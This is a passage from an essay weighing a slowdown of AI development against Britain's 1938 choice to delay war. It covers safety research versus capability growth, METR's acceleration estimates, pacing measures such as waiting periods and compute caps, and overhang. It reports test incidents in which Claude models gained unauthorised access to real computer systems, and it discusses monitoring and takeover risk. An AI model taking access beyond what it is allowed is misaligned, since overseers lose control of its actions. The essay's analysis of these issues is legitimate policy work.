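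British officials also underestimated what Britain would lose by delaying. Grimwood writes that Chamberlain and the chiefs of staff underestimated the Czechoslovak army. If they thought Germany would quickly overrun it anyway, they would not have seen losing its thirty or so divisions as much of a loss.

The errors about the two armies made waiting look better than it was. But they can't fully explain the decision to wait, because the estimates still showed Germany gaining on land. Pischedda finds no evidence that ministers believed Britain and its allies were growing stronger faster than Germany, or that they seriously disputed the intelligence reports. On his reading, ministers had been told the trend was unfavourable but didn't consider it when they made their decision.

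### The question one minister asked

On 22 March 1938, ten days after German troops entered Austria, the Cabinet discussed what to do about Czechoslovakia. The chiefs of staff had advised that nobody could defend it. Britain and its allies might liberate it at the end of a long war, but German bombers would devastate British cities in the meantime. Halifax and Chamberlain proposed pressing the Czechoslovak government to make concessions to the Sudeten Germans.

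One minister, whose name is not in the minutes, objected. He granted that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" If Germany came to dominate central and eastern Europe, he argued, it could use the region's resources to overcome its weakness in a long war, perhaps within a couple of years. He wanted Britain to guarantee Czechoslovakia at once because he thought the circumstances for intervening, though already bad, would be worse later.

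His colleagues replied that war would expose the British people to constant bombing, and that in two years the air force would have up-to-date aircraft and the anti-aircraft units modern weapons. Both points were reasonable, but he had asked how Britain's pace of preparation compared with Germany's and what Germany would gain from the concession, and they told him only about Britain's pace. Most of the Cabinet supported Halifax.

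Nobody asked for a proper comparison until 16 September, when Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, asked the chiefs of staff how the military balance would change if Germany absorbed Czechoslovakia without a fight. Pischedda, citing Murray, says the chiefs could not finish the study before the Munich agreement. Chamberlain therefore settled the terms without the staff study most relevant to whether a delay would help.

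Pischedda explains this as competition neglect, and suggests that it arises when policymakers replace a hard question with two easier ones. The hard question is whether their country would do better to fight now or later, given how both sides will change. The easier ones are what a war would be like now and whether the country could fix its weaknesses if it had time. The first considers the enemy only at its present strength, and the second ignores the enemy altogether. If policymakers conclude that war now would be terrible and that their country could improve, this feels like a reason to wait. The mistake is hard to correct because fighting before one is ready sounds imprudent, whatever the enemy is doing.

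The evidence fits this theory well, but Pischedda interprets silence in the records inconsistently. During the Austrian crisis nobody in the Cabinet mentioned British rearmament as a reason to wait, and he infers that it was too obvious to mention. Nobody discussed how taking Austria would strengthen Germany either, but he treats that as a sign of neglect. Germany's growing strength may also have seemed too obvious to mention. The March meeting is stronger evidence of neglect, because a minister raised the subject and the others did not take it up.

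Ismay's note is a partial exception, because he compared the two sides over time, though he based his argument on the air war. Competition neglect therefore describes British thinking about the land war better than it describes British thinking about the air war.

Hitler's generals made the same mistake in 1938, when they wanted to finish their preparations before attacking Czechoslovakia. According to Murray, Hitler objected that by the time the German army was fully prepared, its opponents would be too, and that what mattered was whether it was superior now. The British Cabinet had not considered this question of relative strength.

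### When a wrong estimate reverses the answer

Aircraft production shows how an error about the rival's rate can make a gain from delay look like a loss. In September 1939 British factories built about 780 aircraft. Someone in 1938 who predicted this exactly, but relied on the Air Staff's figure of 800 a month for Germany, would have concluded that Germany would be pulling ahead by 20 aircraft a month when the war began. In fact Germany was building about 691, so Britain was gaining by nearly 90 a month. The comparison is rough, because the British total includes training aircraft, but an error of 16 per cent in the German figure is enough to reverse the conclusion. When two sides prepare at similar speeds, a modest error about either can exceed the difference between them.

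Nobody in 1938 correctly predicted British output. The Air Ministry expected 8,000 aircraft in the year from April 1939, or about 667 a month. With both errors together, Germany appeared likely to remain about twice as strong in numbers. On those figures, waiting offered Britain little in the air, yet that was where it helped most. On land, the available estimates correctly implied that waiting would do harm.

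In the spring of 1939, British and French staff officers met to plan a common strategy and agreed that time was on their side. They would avoid attacking too early and build up their forces until they matched Germany's, however long that took. After war broke out, the War Cabinet told its planners to assume that the war might last three years, so some preparations would run until 1942. The Allies at last had an explicit plan for using time, and it might have worked if they had been able to choose when to fight. But Germany attacked with more than two years of the plan still to run.

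## Whether safety research gains on AI capability during a slowdown

A slowdown in AI leaves people better prepared only if it slows safety work less than it slows capability. Safety work ranges from reading a model's written reasoning to drafting laws, and a slowdown affects these activities very differently. Safety work as a whole can slow more than capability only if at least one part of it does, and that can happen only under some kinds of slowdown.

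### What different kinds of safety work need

| What the work needs most | Examples | Likely effect of a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The newest models | Testing a model for dishonesty, working out why it misbehaved | Little at first, then slower as researchers exhaust what current models can teach |
| Large amounts of compute | Monitoring AI agents, training models in new ways to see whether they behave better | Faster if developers move compute from capability to safety, slower if a limit on compute covers both |
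| AI assistance | Automated searches for weaknesses, alignment experiments that AI carries out | Slower if better assistants arrive later |
| People and time | Security, laws, outside inspection, theory | Hardly any |

Many projects belong in more than one row. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the company's alignment team, divides the team's work into developing methods and data for training models, and testing whether those models stay honest and harmless. Both kinds of work require a model, and training also requires compute.

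The worst kind of slowdown for safety would delay the release of models without delaying their development. AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they have released, and most researchers at universities and nonprofits can study only the released ones. Such a slowdown would therefore hold back outside safety research while capability kept advancing at the same pace.

A waiting period, like the 14 days Anthropic has promised, helps safety research gain on capability. In the version Amodei proposes for legislation, developers could not use a new model to make future frontier models more capable until the period ended, but they could still study it and use it for safety research.

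Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. The best-known alignment technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also turned erratic language models into products people would pay for. A developer could honestly describe similar work today as either safety or capability research.

Security is the clearest case of work that needs people and time more than new models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Engineers can improve security before the new model exists, and it is best if they do, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

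Laws and inspection bodies also take a long time to set up. British ministers put off much of their slowest work until about half the time between Munich and the war had passed. Governments could repeat that mistake by waiting for better AI models before writing rules for them.

### Whether time without better models is useful

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do alignment research more harm than good. She pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view this achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led the theoretical work, had conceded that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter",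 in which progress would stall and plausible but false speculations would become accepted because nobody could test them.

Belrose's critics replied that the failure of the early theory did not mean the newer methods were working. Training a model to behave politely might only teach it to play a nicer character, without giving it the goals its developers wanted. Others thought the purpose of a pause was to set up regulation and international agreements, which did not require better models. Belrose considered a lasting global pause both unlikely and undesirable. She also put the chance of a catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent, so she had less reason to want extra research time than people who thought the danger was greater.

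Amodei largely agrees with Belrose about 2023. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, which is why he thinks an extra year or two now would be so valuable.

The incidents of summer 2026 support him. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Researchers can now study these faults in models that act on them.

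But Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and had not removed them. It might have done so with more time, or its methods might not have been good enough however long it had. We can't tell which from these incidents. They are also weak evidence about ordinary products, because the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

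Belrose's argument is still a reasonable objection to a very long freeze. Researchers would presumably find the most instructive faults in current models first, and after several years without a new model they might return to speculating about ideas they can't test. A slowdown that let capability advance a little would avoid this, since researchers would occasionally get a new model to study.

Lifland, who wants a much longer delay, writes that the AI Futures Project does not believe developers are "just a year or two away" from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. He calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way "nebulous". The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks is necessary, so he considers an international agreement likely to be essential. Amodei seems to believe that a slowdown in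 the United States could achieve most of what is needed.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He describes Amodei's position as a belief that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that they will do the same for much more powerful ones.

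The disagreement is largely about how well lessons from current models will apply to a superintelligent system. If that system would fail in the ways that current models do, only more effectively, then a year of work on current models addresses the real problem. If it would fail in new ways, researchers need time with systems closer to it, which was Bostrom's reason for saving most of the delay until later. Nobody has shown which is true. Amodei has a good case that extra time would now be useful, but a much weaker case that a year or two would be enough. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, since no one has measured how fast alignment research is approaching its goal.

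### How fast capability is growing

The evidence about capability is much better. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including the performance of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

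The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR suggests that the drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

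Readers cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted material has more than one plausible interpretation.

Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models make it hard to explain the data as one sudden jump followed by progress at the usual rate, though that explanation could fit the public models alone.

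The effect of a slowdown depends on how much Anthropic has already sped up. If it is now moving twice as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, halving its speed would only return it to that earlier pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, halving the speed would leave the company at about two thirds of its old pace, and at 3, at one and a half times its old pace. The pace may also keep rising, because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

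### When AI speeds up both sides

METR tentatively believes that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 2 times. Barring AI from capability research altogether would then cut progress by two fifths. It would not slow safety research, provided that safety researchers could keep using the same models. A waiting period withholds only the newest model, so at present it would have a smaller effect.

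Safety researchers also use AI, and some developers expect it to do much of the work of safety research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says the same system could also do alignment research. If OpenAI is right, slowing the development of automated researchers would also delay some of the best help that safety research could get. OpenAI adds that this is not a reason to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

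Whether AI assistance favours safety or capability depends on how each kind of research works. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, has estimated how much AI must be helping capability researchers. Her reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute used in training, multiplied by improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same compute.
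2. Better algorithms are only one of these two factors. To double the overall pace through software alone, developers must improve their algorithms about two to three times as fast as before.
3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
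4. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the necessary increase is by now perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about twelve times as productive, which is close to her figure, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to help safety researchers for their work to keep up with capability research. Suppose AI multiplies the labour of capability researchers by nine, so that they find better algorithms three times as fast. Suppose also that safety research depends more on labour and less on compute, with a weight of 0.8 on labour instead of 0.5. A ninefold increase in labour would then make safety research almost six times as fast (9 to the power of 0.8), so it would gain on capability research. If AI only tripled the labour of safety researchers, their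 work would go 2.4 times as fast and fall behind. To keep up, they would need about four times as much labour.

The weight of 0.8 is only an illustration, but the comparison shows that safety research could gain from AI assistance even if that assistance helped capability research more, as long as the difference was not too large.

There are reasons to expect a difference. A capability researcher can usually tell from a score whether an idea worked, but an alignment researcher who has trained a model to behave well often cannot tell whether it will keep doing so in a new situation or once it is more capable. AI has so far made the most measurable progress on tasks with clear answers, and alignment has fewer of these than capability research does.

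Some safety research has gone faster than planned. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to be as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty programme, who were rewarded for finding such prompts. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half, with an automated system that it tested on its safeguards against biological weapons. A jailbreak either works or it doesn't, so an automated system can try a great many and learn which succeed.

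AI-written safety research is also useful only if people can trust it. If researchers doubt a model's alignment, they have to check its alignment research, and they can check only so much. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes developers may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable. If he is right, AI will produce more safety research while people become less able to tell whether it is sound.

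### What is known about the pace of safety work

There is no accepted measure of safety readiness to compare with the capability index, whereas Britain's Air Staff could at least count aircraft. This is partly because readiness concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A model may also pass a test because the test was poor rather than because the model is safe, and reported incidents may rise because people are looking harder rather than because models are getting worse.

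Most of the available figures therefore measure what goes into safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and that research led by AI used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is one company's estimate of its own compute use in a single week, and it understates work that needs little compute, such as security and theory. A count of safety researchers would also measure effort rather than results.

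The figure still suggests how much a slowdown could do for safety if developers moved compute to it. Suppose a company halved the compute it devotes to everything except safety, from 94 to 47 per cent of the original total, and moved a tenth of the freed compute to safety. Safety's share would rise from 6 to 10.7 per cent of the original total, an increase of nearly four fifths. If labour and compute mattered equally and the number of researchers stayed the same, safety research would go about a third faster than before the slowdown.

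Using compute for safety can also directly slow capability progress. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent compute overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If all the company's work carried that overhead and its compute supply were fixed, it could do only five sixths as much work.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements that developers could publish: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. It also gave Anthropic's own numbers. All three measurements would be useful for judging a slowdown. The second measures part of safety, but a company could oversee its agents perfectly and still not know how to align a more capable model.

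Dated goals such as the one for jailbreaks are the nearest thing to a record of results. They let outsiders compare what a company planned with what it did and when. They are not a fair sample, though, because a company can choose goals it expects to reach. Even in this case, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" beforehand and warned that progress might be hard to predict. The goal also concerned misuse by people, so meeting it is not evidence of whether a model has the aims its developers intended.

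Anthropic will also publish a yearly assessment of itself. The first section of its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers the aim of solving the technical problems of AI safety. A yearly report may be too infrequent to show whether safety research is gaining on capability, if capability now advances as much in one year as it used to in two.

Outside reviewers can judge whether a company is ready for the models it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A single review like this estimates the risk at one moment, but a series by the same people using the same methods could eventually show a trend.

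Capability progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in pace. Safety work has had some clear successes, but some known faults persist, and no one can state its overall rate of progress. The argument that a slowdown would let safety catch up therefore has to rely on what different kinds of safety work need and whether developers would do that work.

### What would make developers use the time for safety

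A slowdown gives developers time to work on safety, but they could spend it on products instead, or on preparing to go faster once the slowdown ends. Preparing to go faster is especially worrying because developers might then recover much of the lost progress in capability. Researchers would have extra months to study today's models but less time to study the more dangerous ones that followed.

The companies have shown some willingness to use a slowdown for safety work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The company was also responding to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists three areas of work: securing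 its research environments, extending the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research.

Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time. By November it had delayed its own pretraining. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to any security incident, and he was prepared to extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

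In both cases the company decided for itself how to use the time and whether it had done enough. This is better than delaying without a purpose, but competitors and the public have to place a lot of trust in the company. Anthropic expects its published figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, but this forecast does not commit it to giving safety a particular share of its compute.

Embedded evaluators could make such promises more credible. Anthropic has begun working with some, and in November OpenAI started a trial with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that these organisations will independently evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Evaluators with such access might notice if a company announced a pause for safety but did not give its safety teams more people or resources. They could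 not force the company to do so unless a contract or law gave them that power.

A stronger commitment would make the end of the delay depend on results. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. A company under such a rule would have to do safety work to proceed, and rushing that work would not help if it failed the assessment. But somebody would have to decide whether safety had improved enough. Lifland thinks governments should have this power, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing risk is undeveloped.

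He would rather limit how much compute companies may use for AI research and development. Compute is far easier to measure than safety, so there would be less to argue about. But a company could obey such a limit and spend the whole time making its algorithms more efficient. Exempting safety research from the limit would give companies a reason to move people and compute there, but also to call more of their capability research safety.

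## How much time each way of slowing AI would buy

Developers make AI more capable by training models on more compute, by running experiments to find better methods, and increasingly by having AI do the research. Most proposed slowdowns restrict only part of this work, so a measure that lasts for months can delay dangerous capability by only a few days.

### What each measure restricts

The simplest proposal is to halt large training runs. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a weaker version, in which a company stops only its frontier training runs, and a stronger one, in which it also stops small-scale capability research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute for serving customers. During such a pause, companies might still stockpile training data for later, and their staff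 would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

A compute cap limits the share of its compute that a company may use to improve capability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve capability and 19 per cent to serve customers. After reallocation, it would use 20 per cent for capability and 51 per cent for customers. AI models that do capability research also run on the capped compute, so a cap limits both experiments and AI labour.

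Companies would be tempted to relabel their capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds AI up. Lifland and colleagues propose reserving up to about 25 per cent of compute for safety research if companies publish the results and most of the code. Competitors could then use any capability research that a company did under this heading.

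Under a six-month waiting period, the models that developers use to help build the next generation are always at least six months old. A freeze is stricter, because it bars any model above a set level of capability from helping with AI research, however old the model becomes. Neither rule stops a company from training new models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a waiting period in which a company files a digital fingerprint of its new model with an auditor and may then use the model only for safety testing until the period ends. The period would last 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later, and the company could continue training in the meantime.

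Governments could also block models whose safety has not kept pace with their capability, as Amodei proposes. In a common version of this idea, the company has to make a "safety case", a convincing argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it deals with their concerns. The delay can range from none, if every model passes, to indefinite, if a model keeps failing.

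### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several measures would delay two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table combines Lifland's figures with a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | How long it applies | Estimated delay |
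| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Permanently, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Throughout the rapid phase of progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Putting off one pretraining run | Six weeks, once | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
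| Cap of 15 per cent on compute for capability | From January 2027 | About a year to very rapid recursive self-improvement |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. His estimate for the 60 to 90 day period assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use small improvements immediately and lose less time.

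The predicted dates depend heavily on assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the project's model by assuming that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a good experimental score reflects real value. With no slowdown, this version predicts that AI will first outperform top experts in February 2029. If AI's judgement improves as fast as the project assumes, the predicted date is June 2027. Changing this one disputed assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than any measure in the table does.

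The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the individual figures. Suppose a company needs 60 days to develop its next model using its newest one, and would work half as fast using the previous one. If a waiting period makes it use the previous model for the first 14 days, it does 7 days' worth of work in that time and finishes 7 days late. These delays add up, so after four generations it is four weeks behind. If the previous model were only a quarter as useful as the newest, each generation would add 10.5 days of delay. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a much larger one when each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

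A compute cap has its largest effect at the start. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress depends on researchers' labour to the power of 0.55 and research compute to the power of 0.45. By this formula, cutting research compute from 66 to 15 per cent of the total would roughly halve the speed of progress if labour stayed the same. Progress would slow further if AI did much of the labour, because the cap would also limit AI labour.

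The effect then wears off, because the cap is a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grows by 180 per cent a year, as ronbodkin assumes, then after about 17 months its research would have as much compute as it had before the cap. A limit on the absolute amount would not loosen. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model excludes the possibility of AI speeding up its own development through better software alone, which is what the AI Futures Project fears most.

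elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge that a cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, since a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period does more later. Which one does more depends on what is driving progress. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in research compute. If Tadepalli is right, a cap would be more effective than METR's figure suggests, and a waiting period less.

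### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic has tried two of these measures itself. The six-week delay to pretraining lasts from November to January, and the 14-day waiting period applies to any new model that "advances the frontier". Lotz reported that Amodei also listed pauses in model launches among the company's voluntary steps.

Lifland's estimate of the training delay's effect is so small largely because Anthropic's research continued during the delay. A run that starts in January can use everything researchers have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6 per cent faster than it is with existing models, the company loses two and a half days of progress. The 6 per cent is worked backwards from Lifland's result, but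 a small figure is plausible because the company can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

The 14-day waiting period would buy more time if Anthropic kept to it, even though it sounds like the smaller concession, because it applies to one model after another. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and also values the practice it would give.

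Amodei considers six weeks a long time, and he and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was thinking of the race between American companies. A company can lose much of its lead over its competitors while hardly changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous system. Investors were apparently not alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

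It is also uncertain how much pretraining Anthropic would have done in those weeks without the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic used such a public announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Even if the pause delays AI progress very little, the security work done during it could make it worthwhile.

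### Whether to block only unsafe models

Lifland and colleagues think that limits based on risk are the best system in principle. In their example, the probability of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 per cent at full speed, but about 40 per cent if regulators held each of three companies to an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. Companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. Unlike a compute cap, risk limits would also give them a reason to choose designs that are less efficient but easier to oversee.

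The same group opposes relying on this system now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A thief could also steal the methods for building a dangerous model from a company before it has built or deployed one.

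Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They might officially certify dangerous models as safe, or halt development for too long. Companies would also have less reason to run tests in which a model might do something alarming.

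These objections are strong against using safety cases alone, but weaker if a waiting period or a cap is also in place, because either would provide some delay even when an auditor wrongly approved a model. Westover's preferred stopgaps, which are automatic in this way, include a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, and a cap on research compute at either zero or a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

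### Overhang

Unused chips and ideas, called an overhang, can build up while a limit is in force. When the limit ends, developers may use them all at once, and capability may jump. Critics of a pause argue that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress because people would have less time to learn from intermediate models.

The risk grows with the length of the halt. If available compute grew by 180 per cent a year, the first training run after a one-year halt could use 2.8 times as much compute as the last one before it, along with any better methods researchers had found. A compute cap creates a similar risk. A company that had cut research from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute could more than quadruple its research compute as soon as the cap ended, by taking chips back from its customers.

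Lifland and colleagues call such compute "dry tinder". They worry about it most in long international agreements, which could break down after years of accumulation. Their own proposed agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would deprive both sides of their stockpiles if the deal collapsed.

Supporters of slowing AI have several replies. Irving's stronger pause would let fewer new ideas build up, because it would stop capability research as well as training. The design by annawang avoids the problem by letting training continue and delaying only the use of the result. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He favours adjusting the speed of development as security and institutions become more or less able to cope.

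Advocates of a long pause reply that a proper one would also restrain the growth of compute and last until there was agreement that development was safe. That answers the objection only if they can control when the pause ends. Britain and France planned in 1939 to build up their forces for as long as necessary, but Germany attacked in the west eight months into the war. A sensible limit on AI should therefore include rules for lifting it gradually, and people should judge it partly by what would happen if it collapsed early.

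### When to use a limited delay

A company or country that slows down alone can delay only so long before a rival catches up. There is a good case for saving most of that delay until AI is close to the dangerous level. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant percentage cap gains most of its time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. They think time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with alignment. Bostrom's proposal to reach roughly human-level AI and then pause briefly rests on similar reasoning.

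But a government that waits may act too late. If AI research were going four times as fast by then, a regulator that took three months to act would allow as much progress as a year used to bring. Politicians might also change their minds, or might not agree that AI had reached the chosen level until AI was well beyond it. Westover adds that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas a company that accepts a costly delay now shows other companies and governments that it is serious.

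Lifland and colleagues would slow AI aggressively from about the point when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. They disagree about whether to start that now, but they all favour a moderate trial now so that institutions can learn how to slow AI. This is a reasonable compromise, and a waiting period suits it well. The waiting period is a small burden at first and has more effect as AI does more of the research, so nobody has to decide that the dangerous moment has arrived.

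### What a delay costs

If AI would cure diseases, some people it could have saved will die during a delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive, on average, than it loses. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the necessary reduction would be a tenth as large. A second year of delay would need a similar further reduction, which is harder to achieve if the most useful safety work comes first.

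Some of the benefit of slowing AI may be available without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that can take extra compute for safety from either its customers or its capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service now, but better models still arrive on time. Taking it from research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for improvements. Which option harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the finished technology.

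In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The result depends on how quickly safety research turns compute into useful knowledge, which nobody has measured well. If safety work needs calendar time more than compute, a delay is worth more than the model implies.

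A more drastic fear is that AI development, once paused, would never properly restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that nervous investors could easily end. On this view, a pause would probably become an AI winter, leaving only the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers a very long stop unlikely, since people would hardly forget about something so valuable. She also thinks slowing AI too much would do only a tiny amount of harm compared with slowing it too little.

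Wolajacy's fear about investment is more plausible for a complete halt than for a compute cap. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would have more than twice as much compute for serving paying customers, so investors would still have a business to finance.

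## What rival developers do while one side slows

A developer that slows down alone gains time only until another developer builds the dangerous system. The amount of time depends on the size of its lead and on whether its rivals could keep up their pace without its work to copy.

### How far ahead the United States is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

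Those figures seem to end before July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, describes K3 as probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

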